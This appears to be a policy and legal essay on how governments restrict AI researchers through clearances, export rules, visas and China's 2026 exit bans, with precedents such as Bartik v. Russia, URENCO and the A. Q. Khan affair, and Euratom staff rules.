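The first serious attempt to extend clearances to private AI research concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods.

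The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a right for the agency to see important findings first. Reuters's two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

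So far the NSA seems to have got what it wanted by asking. It tried the same approach after it became worried about academic research on codes in the late 1970s. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Some did, but others refused and published anyway. The agency's task is easier now because it has to persuade only three companies, which want government contracts, rather than hundreds of tenured professors.

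Sam Altman said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds. Castro (2026) disagreed in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, arguing that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed to attack. He compared the plan to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware to which the government would hold spare keys. The proposal failed after a researcher found a flaw. The comparison is loose because the Clipper Chip was meant to let the government read people's messages, not choose who may do research, but it does support Castro's point that outside researchers can find mistakes the government has missed.

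Cryptographic weaknesses are better suited to classification than training methods are. A weakness is a specific mathematical fact that a few people can write down and keep secret, and the NSA would obviously want to know it first. But other people can find the same fact. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two American companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports his view, although their statement didn't say whether they found the same ones.

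The proposals could also drive out people who already know the secrets. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it. For example, a British mathematician who found a weakness in October could lose access to her notes by January, with no prospect of a clearance and little reason to stay. She would still remember the method, and she would not have signed an SF-312. If officials had validly classified the method, disclosing it might still be a crime under American law, but prosecuting her would be much harder once she had moved to a laboratory in London.

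## State limits on working for foreigners and leaving the country

A British mathematician who leaves an American laboratory for one in London has to consider US export law as well as secrecy law. The Commerce Department's export rules cover both goods and knowledge, so she may need a licence to explain her method to a colleague in London if it is on the list of controlled technologies. The United States also limits the help its citizens may give to Chinese chip factories, and China stops some of its AI specialists from going abroad.

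### Telling a foreign colleague

The deemed export rule applies export controls inside the United States. If a company would need a licence to send a technology to China, it also needs one to release that technology to a Chinese citizen in its California office. Discussing the technology with her counts as a release, and so does letting her inspect equipment in a way that reveals how it works. The Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it treats green-card holders and people with asylum like Americans. In 2014 Intevac, a California equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle charges that included giving a Russian employee access to controlled technology without a licence.

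Most academic research falls outside the rule. Anyone may share technology that is already public. Universities and companies may also share the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish, if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore help develop a new chip design that her team plans to publish. If a chipmaker pays for the project in return for a veto over the paper, the university may need a licence before she can continue.

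AI companies can't use this exemption for training methods they keep secret. But most of those methods aren't on the control list, so a Chinese citizen can usually join a training team in San Francisco without an export licence. The Commerce Department came closer to covering such work in January 2025, when it added the weights of the most capable closed models to the list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Four months later the department said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

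If the department listed training methods, laboratories might need licences for a large part of their staff, because so many AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in China, though many of them will have green cards by now and so not need a licence. Each licence would cover only the employer that applied for it. A competitor hiring one of these researchers would have to apply for its own licence and might wait months, so a rule meant to keep technology from China would also help American laboratories retain staff.

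### Americans in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting some of the work Americans do in China, even if they share no American technology. A "US person" now needs a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at a factory there. The term covers citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, and anyone inside the United States. Support includes servicing a machine, even one built in Japan without American parts. The rule applies to factories that make logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above set thresholds.

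Congress had let the Commerce Department control Americans' help with weapons of mass destruction. The department reasoned that advanced chips could help a military develop such weapons, so it used this power to restrict some work on those chips, with five days' notice.

Chinese chip companies had hired many Chinese-born engineers who had become Americans while working in Silicon Valley. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. ASML, the Dutch chipmaking equipment company, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Chinese equipment maker Naura took its American engineers off development work, and the Financial Times reported that the memory chipmaker YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

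News reports described nothing on the scale claimed in a widely shared social media thread, which said that every American in the industry had resigned overnight. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the resignations. The department soon explained that clerical work didn't count as support, and in 2023 it exempted most individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries. The exemption let an engineer employed by ASML go back to her customers but didn't cover one employed by YMTC.

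Some people could keep their jobs by changing their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the equipment maker AMEC after a long career in California, had been an American citizen, but by 2025 his company's annual report listed him as Chinese.

For those who stayed American, the rule worked like a noncompete covering a whole country's most advanced factories, but it didn't need a judge to find it reasonable. It didn't affect Chinese citizens who had learned the same skills at Intel in Oregon and gone home. It also didn't stop Chinese companies from improving. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, although SMIC had bought foreign machines and hired foreign-trained engineers well before the rule.

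An American may still build chatbots for Alibaba in Hangzhou, unless she knows her work will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department could try to extend its chip rule to AI training by arguing that powerful models help people design such weapons. That argument would be at least as direct as the one it made for the chip rule.

### Visas tied to one employer

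A visa can tie foreign researchers to their employer even if they have signed no promise to stay. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, lets them work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. Since 2000, H-1B holders have been able to start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition. If they quit before finding a new job, they normally have up to 60 days to get another sponsor, change to another visa or leave the country. Many leading researchers instead hold an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, and can't start a new job until the government approves the new employer's petition.

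The wait for permanent residence is much longer. Citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than about 7% of the employment-based green cards issued each year, so Indian and Chinese applicants can wait many years. A researcher who changes employers while waiting usually keeps her place in the queue, but her new employer may have to repeat much of the paperwork.

The economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found in 2019 that skilled workers on temporary visas changed employers voluntarily about as often as similar Americans, but moved much more often once they got permanent residence, which suggests that some had been waiting for a green card before leaving. The finding may not apply well to researchers whom several laboratories want to hire, because a large competitor's lawyers can file a visa petition within days. A researcher who wants to start her own company will have more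 trouble, since she needs a business that can sponsor her.

In Britain, a visa can make a noncompete much harsher. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa usually has 60 days to find another sponsor after her job ends. If her contract bars her from joining a competitor for twelve months, and only competitors want her skills, she may have to leave the country long before the noncompete expires. Garden leave avoids this problem because she remains employed and paid. The Global Talent visa, which many AI researchers could qualify for, also avoids it because it isn't tied to an employer.

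None of these visa rules keeps a person in the country. A researcher who loses her sponsor has to leave, and that country's government has no say in whom she works for next.

### How China's travel curbs grew

China's controls work in the opposite direction. They developed in stages over about eighteen months, and only some of them appear in published law.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned such trips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* listed the reported concerns as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model had surprised American companies two months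 earlier, had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the controls at DeepSeek began in 2026, but The Information reported them a year earlier.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told two startup founders based abroad that they couldn't leave China. It had summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing and asked them about possible breaches of the rules on foreign investment. The two had co-founded Manus, an AI agent startup with Chinese origins and a Singapore headquarters, which Meta bought in 2025 for $2 billion. This account comes from Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relied on a Financial Times report citing three people with knowledge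 of the matter. In April officials demanded that Meta undo the purchase, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), again citing unnamed sources, reported that government agencies had begun requiring people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Founders, researchers and executives were among those affected, but Nusca wrote that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. The Next Web reported that staff also had to hand their passports to their employers. China has long limited the travel of officials, academics and managers at state companies, but it had not previously been known to restrict staff at private AI companies in this way.

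In late September, Bloomberg reported that agencies had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval for foreign travel, even for short trips, according to a Korean summary of the report by 정 (2026), *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff were affected, as the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026) pointed out in *怕都跑去美國？*. An executive whose children stay in Beijing has a strong reason to come back, so a government can let him attend a meeting abroad with less risk of losing him.

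### What the September rules allow

On 31 July, between the May and September reports, China's cabinet, the State Council, published new rules on leaving the country. Premier Li Qiang had signed them on 22 July as Order No. 841, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026), and they took effect on 15 September. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving.

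| What the citizen has done | Who may impose the ban | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
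| Broken export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

The third ground is the most likely to affect AI researchers. Officials justified it by saying that some people had gone abroad and transferred technology illegally, according to a translated Q&A in Zhitongcaijing's *What regulations are in place to regulate the exit management* (2026).

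Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the third ground as requiring an actual violation, so officials may not stop someone only because of her occupation or employer (*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*). But a violation could be easy to allege. China has restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020, and Song and Guan warn that a conversation or remote access to a computer system might count as a transfer abroad. They advise companies to look closely at employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. The rules don't require a court to find that the person broke the law, so the ministry that makes the accusation can also impose the ban.

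Article 6 requires the authority to tell a banned person in writing the "facts, reasons, basis, and avenues of redress", unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban on the technology ground is by definition about security, so officials could use this exception in almost any case that involves an AI researcher. The researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport, where border officers may tell her only what the deciding authority has passed on. The rules don't name a body that hears appeals. Under China's general law on administrative review, a request to reconsider a ministry's decision goes to the same ministry.

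Since 2013, Article 12 of the *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) has let State Council departments stop a citizen from leaving because "the national security or interest may be compromised". Article 12 remains in force and is broader than the new technology ground, because it requires no violation and sets no time limit. Taiwan's government therefore overstates the change when it says the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Japan's export control centre, CISTEC (2026), suggested that the new rules give bans like the one on Manus's founders a clear legal basis, but the older law could probably have supported that ban too. For someone facing a ban, the main change is the right to written reasons, unless officials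 invoke the exception.

Neither text sets up the approval system that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan write that Order No. 841 creates no new requirement for approval to leave, and they distinguish an employer's internal travel controls from a formal ban that border officers enforce. Suppose a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule wants to attend a conference in Singapore. Article 4 gives officials no ground to stop her. But if her employer has her passport and an agency tells the employer not to return it, she can't travel, and nobody has issued a decision that she could challenge. China's Passport Law forbids unlawfully withholding a passport, but an engineer who wants to keep her job is unlikely to sue. Article 4 has even less bearing on her husband and children, who may never have handled any technology.

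The second ground could affect researchers who spend time abroad. The advocacy group Human Rights in China objected that officials would judge what people had done in other countries (HRIC, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thought officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. He added that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). By early December, no widely reported case had shown how officials use the technology ground against an AI researcher.

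Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens. A separate article of the 2012 law lets China stop foreigners from leaving if, for example, they are criminal suspects or a court has barred them because of a pending civil case. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a Shanghai-born researcher who settled in California and became a US citizen is a foreigner under Chinese law.

### The right to leave

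Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right by law if necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights.

Under the test that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, set out for that condition in 1999, a restriction must actually protect the interest it is meant to protect, do so in the least intrusive way, and cause the individual no disproportionate harm. A state would fail this test if it stopped someone from leaving merely because he held state secrets. Freedom to leave covers short trips as well as emigration, and it includes the right to get a passport. The committee's comments carry weight with courts but don't bind governments.

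The best-known case is that of Arkadiy Bartik, a rocket engineer who joined Raduga, a Soviet state corporation that developed rocket and space devices, in 1977. He promised several times not to reveal secrets, and a 1989 promise also mentioned limits on foreign travel. He resigned in August 1996. A few months later he applied for a passport to visit his father, who had fallen ill in Germany, where he lived. Officials refused to issue one until 2001. A government commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons, and a Moscow court then upheld it because two of Bartik's old workbooks contained extracts from top-secret documents. He received a passport in October 2001, after the full five years, and later moved to the United States.

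The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bartik in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). It applied Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to leave in nearly the same words as the UN treaty. The founding members of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, had never restricted their citizens' private travel abroad. By then, many formerly communist countries had dropped their limits on people who knew secrets. Armenia and Ukraine still stopped such people from emigrating permanently but did not restrict their private trips, while Azerbaijan restricted both.

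The court's main reason was that a person who wanted to betray secrets could pass them on in many ways without going abroad or even meeting anyone. The ban therefore did little to protect the secrets and harmed Bartik greatly. The court repeated that reason in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), where it awarded each applicant between €3,500 and €5,000 and noted that Russia still hadn't changed its law more than eleven years after *Bartik*. Russia left the convention in 2022.

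These rules have limited force in several AI powers. China signed the UN treaty in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. It has a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the Human Rights Committee can't review travel bans in mainland China. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates haven't joined the treaty. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people couldn't rely on it directly in American courts.

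Americans' freedom to leave the country depends on the U.S. Constitution, which allows the government to restrict it in some cases. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. American citizens generally need a passport to leave the country, so the government could use the same power to stop someone from leaving. But Agee had already done serious damage, and the decision gives little support for restricting a researcher who has only changed jobs.

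Britain is a party to the UN treaty but has never ratified Protocol No. 4, so *Bartik* doesn't bind it. The protocol does bind France and Germany. Even a state that has accepted all these duties may suspend the right to leave in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government might call a race to build the most powerful AI such an emergency, but it would struggle to show that the threat was imminent enough.

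### Do exit bans keep talent?

The argument for an exit ban is stronger in AI than it was in Bartik's case. The court thought of a secret as something a person could send by telephone. A researcher's tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which training runs will fail, is hard to send that way because she passes it on by working beside other people for months. If she can't leave China, an American laboratory can't put her on its training team, whatever it offers to pay. An exit ban also doesn't require anyone to prove later that she disclosed something, and trade secret suits tend to fail for lack of that proof.

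Exit bans can keep people in. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. After the government closed the border around West Berlin in August 1961, emigration fell to a small fraction of its earlier rate.

This argument supports a much narrower measure than China's. If the danger is that a researcher will join a foreign laboratory, a state can forbid that job, as the United States does for former intelligence officers, without stopping her from visiting family abroad. Taiwan's rule falls in between. Since 2022, people who work on its most sensitive technologies with substantial government funding have needed approval to visit mainland China, both during that work and for three years afterward, but they may travel anywhere else. China's government could answer that it can't enforce a promise not to take a foreign job once someone has settled in California. That is true,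 and it is why a state might prefer to act at the border, but the same reasoning would justify preventing almost any skilled person from leaving.

Critics usually object that exit bans make people leave sooner. A student who wants an international career now has to choose between staying in China and going abroad before she becomes important enough to restrict. Bloomberg made this point in its September report, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026). East Germany offers some evidence for it. Around 30,000 people left in July 1961, more than in any month since 1953, partly because they feared the government was about to close the border. But they had many other reasons to go, and life in Beijing in 2026 is far more attractive to a young engineer than life in East Germany was.

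People who leave early tend to stay away. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that 87 of the 100 leading Chinese AI researchers it studied, all of whom worked at American institutions in 2019, were still at American institutions. China has spent heavily to bring such people home. Someone considering an offer from Alibaba must now ask whether she could return to California if the job went badly, and whether her children could study abroad. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie's centre on China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, Nusca reported.

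China may depend less than it used to on researchers returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Travel curbs could therefore keep most of a team like DeepSeek's in China while deterring a smaller group of recruits from returning. Those recruits may matter more than their number suggests, because they bring back what they learned in American laboratories.

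Nobody can yet measure which effect is larger. The approval rules for private companies are months old, officials don't publish the names or number of people they restrict, and no record shows when a student stays in Boston because of the policy. The Manus case may already discourage founders abroad from going to Beijing when the planning agency summons them. Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore, where China couldn't stop them from travelling, but they lost that freedom when they went to Beijing for a meeting.

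## Which law would bind the staff of an international AI project

An English judge can order a researcher not to join a competitor, and Chinese border officers can stop an engineer at the airport. An international AI project would have no judges or border officers of its own, so it would have to rely on those of its member states. Its legal form would determine which ones it could rely on.

The states could create an organisation by treaty, like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They could form a company, as Britain, Germany and the Netherlands did with URENCO, which enriches uranium. They could also leave researchers in their national laboratories and sign an agreement to share the work, which is roughly how NATO members handle nuclear information.

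| | Treaty organisation | Company owned by several states | National laboratories under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researcher | The organisation | The company, usually through a subsidiary where she works | Her home laboratory |
| Who hears a dispute about her job | An administrative tribunal | The courts of the country where she works | The courts of her home country |
| Who grants clearance | National authorities vet her, and the organisation may then authorise access | The country where she works | Her home government, whose decision the partners agree to accept |
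| Who can punish a breach | The organisation can discipline her, but only a state can prosecute | The company can sue or dismiss her, and the host state can prosecute | Her laboratory can dismiss her, and her home state or the state where she leaked can prosecute |

### Immunity and staff tribunals

States give international organisations immunity so that the host country can't use its courts to control an institution that belongs to all its members. Immunity also puts the organisation largely beyond the host's employment law. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt through an outside company. They sued the agency, claiming that German law had made them its employees, but the German courts refused to hear the claim. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, largely because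 the men could have gone to the agency's own appeals board. An AI project that claimed immunity but gave its staff nowhere else to complain might lose that immunity in a European court.

Most international organisations accept the authority of an administrative tribunal over disputes with their staff. The IAEA and CERN both use the tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which hears complaints from the staff of dozens of organisations. A researcher must normally finish her employer's internal appeal first and then file within 90 days. The judges check whether the organisation had the power to make the decision, followed its own procedure, applied the law correctly, considered the essential facts and acted for a proper purpose, but not whether they would have made the same decision themselves. They can cancel the decision and award money.

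The tribunal has ruled against the wishes of powerful governments. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. The next year, the tribunal held that the dismissal was unlawful.

Only current and former staff, or people claiming through them, can bring a case before the tribunal, so the organisation can't ask it for an injunction if a researcher resigns to join a rival. It would have to go to a national court and give up its immunity for that case, and the judge may still refuse to enforce the restriction.

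This problem would be acute for a project in San Francisco, because California bans noncompetes. The project's staff rules could still include one, and immunity might prevent a former employee from asking a local judge to strike it down. If the project asked the same judge to enforce the clause, the ban would prevent it unless the treaty overrode state law, as the US Constitution allows. The treaty would also need to spell out the immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation relying on the general American statute has only as much immunity as a foreign government, which can be sued over its commercial activities.

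### Rules that outlast the job

IAEA inspectors learn how member states run their nuclear plants, so the agency has to bind them to secrecy. Under Article VII of its Statute, as quoted in an IAEA circular, staff "shall not disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information" learned in their work. The same article leaves their terms of employment to the agency's Board of Governors, according to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette. The article doesn't restrict an inspector's next job or set a penalty for a leak. The state news agency IRNA (2021) reported that an Iranian spokesman cited the article in a 2021 protest that IAEA reports revealed too much. The article offered Iran no remedy.

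Euratom, the nuclear community that six European states founded in 1957, has a stronger rule. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) covers officials, contractors and anyone else whose dealings with the community give them access to classified nuclear information. They must keep it secret "even after such duties or relations have ceased". Each member state must treat a breach as a breach of its own secrecy rules, and must "prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who commits such an infringement" if the Commission or another member state concerned asks.

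Article 194 also divides responsibility for security among the member states. A Euratom installation follows its host country's security rules, and each member state appoints an official body to apply them, under a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Communities. Every member must recognise clearances granted by the others, so a physicist cleared by France can work on classified material in Italy without a second investigation. The same rule would save an AI project months of vetting, but one member's lax checks could put the whole project's secrets at risk.

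The Staff Regulations of the European Union (2025), which also cover Euratom's officials, control where a person works next, unlike Article VII and Article 194. Under Article 16, anyone who plans to take a job within two years of leaving must tell their old institution. The institution may forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to the person's last three years of work and "could lead to a conflict with the legitimate interests of the institution". If the institution doesn't answer within 30 working days, the person may take the job. The rule also covers temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Annual information 2024* (2025), so an AI project could apply a similar one to researchers on short contracts.

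An employer has to draft a noncompete years before it knows which job the worker will want. Under Article 16, officials judge the specific job once she has an offer. That could produce fairer decisions, since they might approve a post in hospital software and refuse one in model training. But Article 16 doesn't require the institution to pay her while she waits, and the institution making the decision has an interest in stopping her.

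The EU's courts give former staff limited help. They overturn a ban only if the institution made a manifest error of assessment, and a perceived risk of conflict can justify one, according to Renouveau & Démocratie's *OFFICI@L Legal Newsletter 106* (2025), a staff union's bulletin. An English judge, by contrast, made Dyson prove that its noncompete was no wider than it needed. Officials applying Article 16 must still consider the former employee's interests. The rules of Europe's Rail (2018), an EU research partnership, recognise a former employee's fundamental right to work.

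So far, EU institutions have used Article 16 mainly to prevent conflicts of interest, not to keep technical knowledge from rivals. The European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the publication of information concerning occupational activities* (2022) covers 25 decisions in 2021 about 18 former senior managers. A court might scrutinize a two-year ban on a 28-year-old engineer more closely, because the engineer has more to lose than a senior official near retirement.

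Two other articles of the regulations would matter to an AI researcher. Article 17 forbids her to disclose information she received in the line of duty until it becomes public. If she invents something related to the Union's work within a year of leaving, Article 18 presumes that she made it in connection with her old job, and it belongs to the Union unless someone proves otherwise. A rival that hired her might keep her away from new training methods for that year, because it couldn't be sure of owning what she invented. The presumption also means that the old employer doesn't have to prove where an idea came from, a burden that defeats many trade secret suits.

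CERN has little reason to control where its visiting scientists work next, because its founders wanted knowledge to spread. Its 1953 convention rules out "work for military requirements" and requires that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". More than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines. Most are employees of universities and institutes elsewhere, and they are supposed to take what they learn home with them.

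People who call for a "CERN for AI" often mean that states should pool money and computing power, and they don't always intend to copy this part of the convention. A project that published its training methods would not need most of the secrecy rules in Euratom's Article 194, but it would also give those methods to every competitor. If it published only its safety research, the staff who train its models would need rules closer to Euratom's, even if its safety researchers worked under rules like CERN's.

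### Why the members would have to legislate

If a former EU official takes a job despite a ban under Article 16, the Commission has no police to stop her. It can withhold part of her pension as a disciplinary penalty, but a researcher who leaves at 30 has hardly any pension to lose. Article 22 lets the Commission claim damages for serious misconduct in connection with her duties, but that may not cover what she does after she leaves.

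An official who sold a secret to a competitor probably wouldn't be immune from prosecution. Under Article 23, officials have immunity "solely in the interests of the Union", and it covers their official acts, which wouldn't include the sale. Even if immunity did apply, the institution could waive it. The main obstacle to prosecution is that breaking a staff rule is a crime only if a state has made it one.

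Euratom's members promised to apply their own secrecy laws to the community's secrets. An AI project would need a similar promise in its treaty, and most members would then have to change their laws, because a statute that protects a government's own classified documents may not cover a training method that belongs to an international organisation. The members would also have to agree on what counts as a secret. Otherwise a researcher could go to prison in one member state for describing a method that is legal to describe in another.

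Some states already have some of the laws they would need. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose a trade secret without authority for the benefit of a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. That could cover a researcher who passed the project's methods to a foreign government. It would be much harder to use against someone who joined a private company abroad, unless prosecutors could connect the company to its government.

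### URENCO and A. Q. Khan

A company has no immunity unless a treaty gives it some. URENCO's staff work under Dutch employment law at Almelo in the Netherlands and under English law at Capenhurst in Cheshire. States don't have to own all the shares in such a company. In 2013 the British and Dutch governments owned URENCO together with two private German utilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), which stressed that the governments, not the shareholders, were ultimately responsible for protecting the company's know-how.

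The governments had accepted that responsibility in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970. The treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), created a Joint Committee with one representative from each country. The committee decides unanimously whether centrifuge information may leave the three countries, and it can give the company binding instructions. Each government names an agency to run security on its own territory. It must protect shared secrets as strictly as its own secrets of the same grade, and must always meet a minimum standard agreed by the partners.

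If one partner loses another's secrets, or has reason to suspect a leak, it must tell the other without delay. But any investigation and prosecution are "entirely within the competence" of the country where the leak happened. The other governments may send evidence, and they have a right to learn the outcome.

The partners also accepted something like a noncompete for themselves by promising not to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the joint venture, but they put no such limit on staff. If a government withdraws, the security rules stay in force until the partners agree on a replacement. An AI project would benefit from the same provision, because a departing member would take home every researcher it had lent.

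The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan tested these controls almost at once. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined FDO, an Amsterdam firm that did research for URENCO. As a citizen of a fourth country, he needed the Joint Committee's approval to work on the project, but the security officer responsible never told the committee about him, according to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair. The file gives conflicting versions of Khan's clearance. In one, he should have seen nothing above "restricted", the lowest grade.

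Khan nevertheless spent 16 days at the Almelo plant translating details of a German centrifuge. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, told Dutch investigators that Khan asked him in 1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. Veerman also said he was repeatedly offered a free ticket to Pakistan, according to a later inquiry published in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen. He blamed his dismissal on the affair.

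In 1975 FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work because of security concerns. Later that year he went to Pakistan on holiday and didn't return to his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister at the time, said three decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so the agency could follow him and learn more (Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). If Lubbers remembered correctly, the Dutch lost their best chance to stop Khan because of a request from a government outside the partnership.

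After he left, Khan wrote to URENCO staff and contractors for more information, sometimes through other people. One of his main suppliers was Henk Slebos, a friend from university whose employer had worked for URENCO's Dutch branch. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper and Mian, 2007) reports that the employer dismissed Slebos in 1976 after URENCO complained that he kept turning up where he wasn't supposed to be. Slebos then supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme for almost three decades.

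Britain seems to have heard about the breach very late. In January 1980 a member of Parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to report it (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W*, 1980). She replied that a Dutch report had examined how far Dutch officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing. If they had reasonable grounds for suspicion in 1975, the treaty required them to tell their partners then. The Dutch gave Britain the report in confidence but didn't publish the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) until December 2005.

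The Dutch prosecution of Khan failed. Prosecutors didn't seek an arrest warrant because they had no way to extradite him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. In November 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and in 1986 prosecutors decided not to prosecute him again. Some of the secrets he had handled were German, but under the treaty Germany could not prosecute a leak that happened in the Netherlands.

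The partners' rules could have kept Khan out by requiring the Joint Committee's approval, but one person at the edge of the project didn't ask for it. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told Parliament in 1979 that the three governments agreed the security rules together and each applied them on its own territory (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1979 vol 969 cc261-3W*). Britain and Germany therefore depended on Dutch officials to supervise a Dutch contractor. An AI project would depend in the same way on the countries that hosted its data centres, chip suppliers and outside engineers.

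A noncompete would have made no difference, since Khan's next employer was a foreign government over which Dutch courts had no power. *Part 1* finds no sign that he joined FDO to spy, and suggests that India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind. If so, he could have passed even careful vetting in 1972, and the project needed to keep checking its staff after hiring them.

### National laboratories that share their work

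Governments could start a joint project faster by leaving researchers where they already work. A scientist at a national laboratory would keep her contract, her clearance and her duties under her own country's secrecy law, and the partners would only have to agree on what to share. NATO's 1964 agreement on atomic information, reproduced in Officiële Bekendmakingen (1964), limits access to cleared citizens of member states. Rank or clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to the information.

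The weakness of this arrangement is that each scientist's main legal loyalty is to her own government. If her government is already entitled to use what she knows, its use of that knowledge is hardly an accidental leak, and a partner that regrets sharing information has no contract with her to enforce. The British team at Los Alamos took its experience home for this reason.

French scientists caused a harder problem because France wasn't a party to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to pass atomic information to others without each other's consent. The British-run laboratory in Montreal employed several scientists who had fled France. One of them, Hans von Halban, visited his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris in late 1944, with permission from British officials. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was furious and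 had Halban kept in North America for about a year. After the war, other French scientists from Montreal went home and joined France's new atomic energy commission. The agreement bound only the governments that signed it, so neither could use it to stop a French scientist from working for France.

### What the AI proposals leave open

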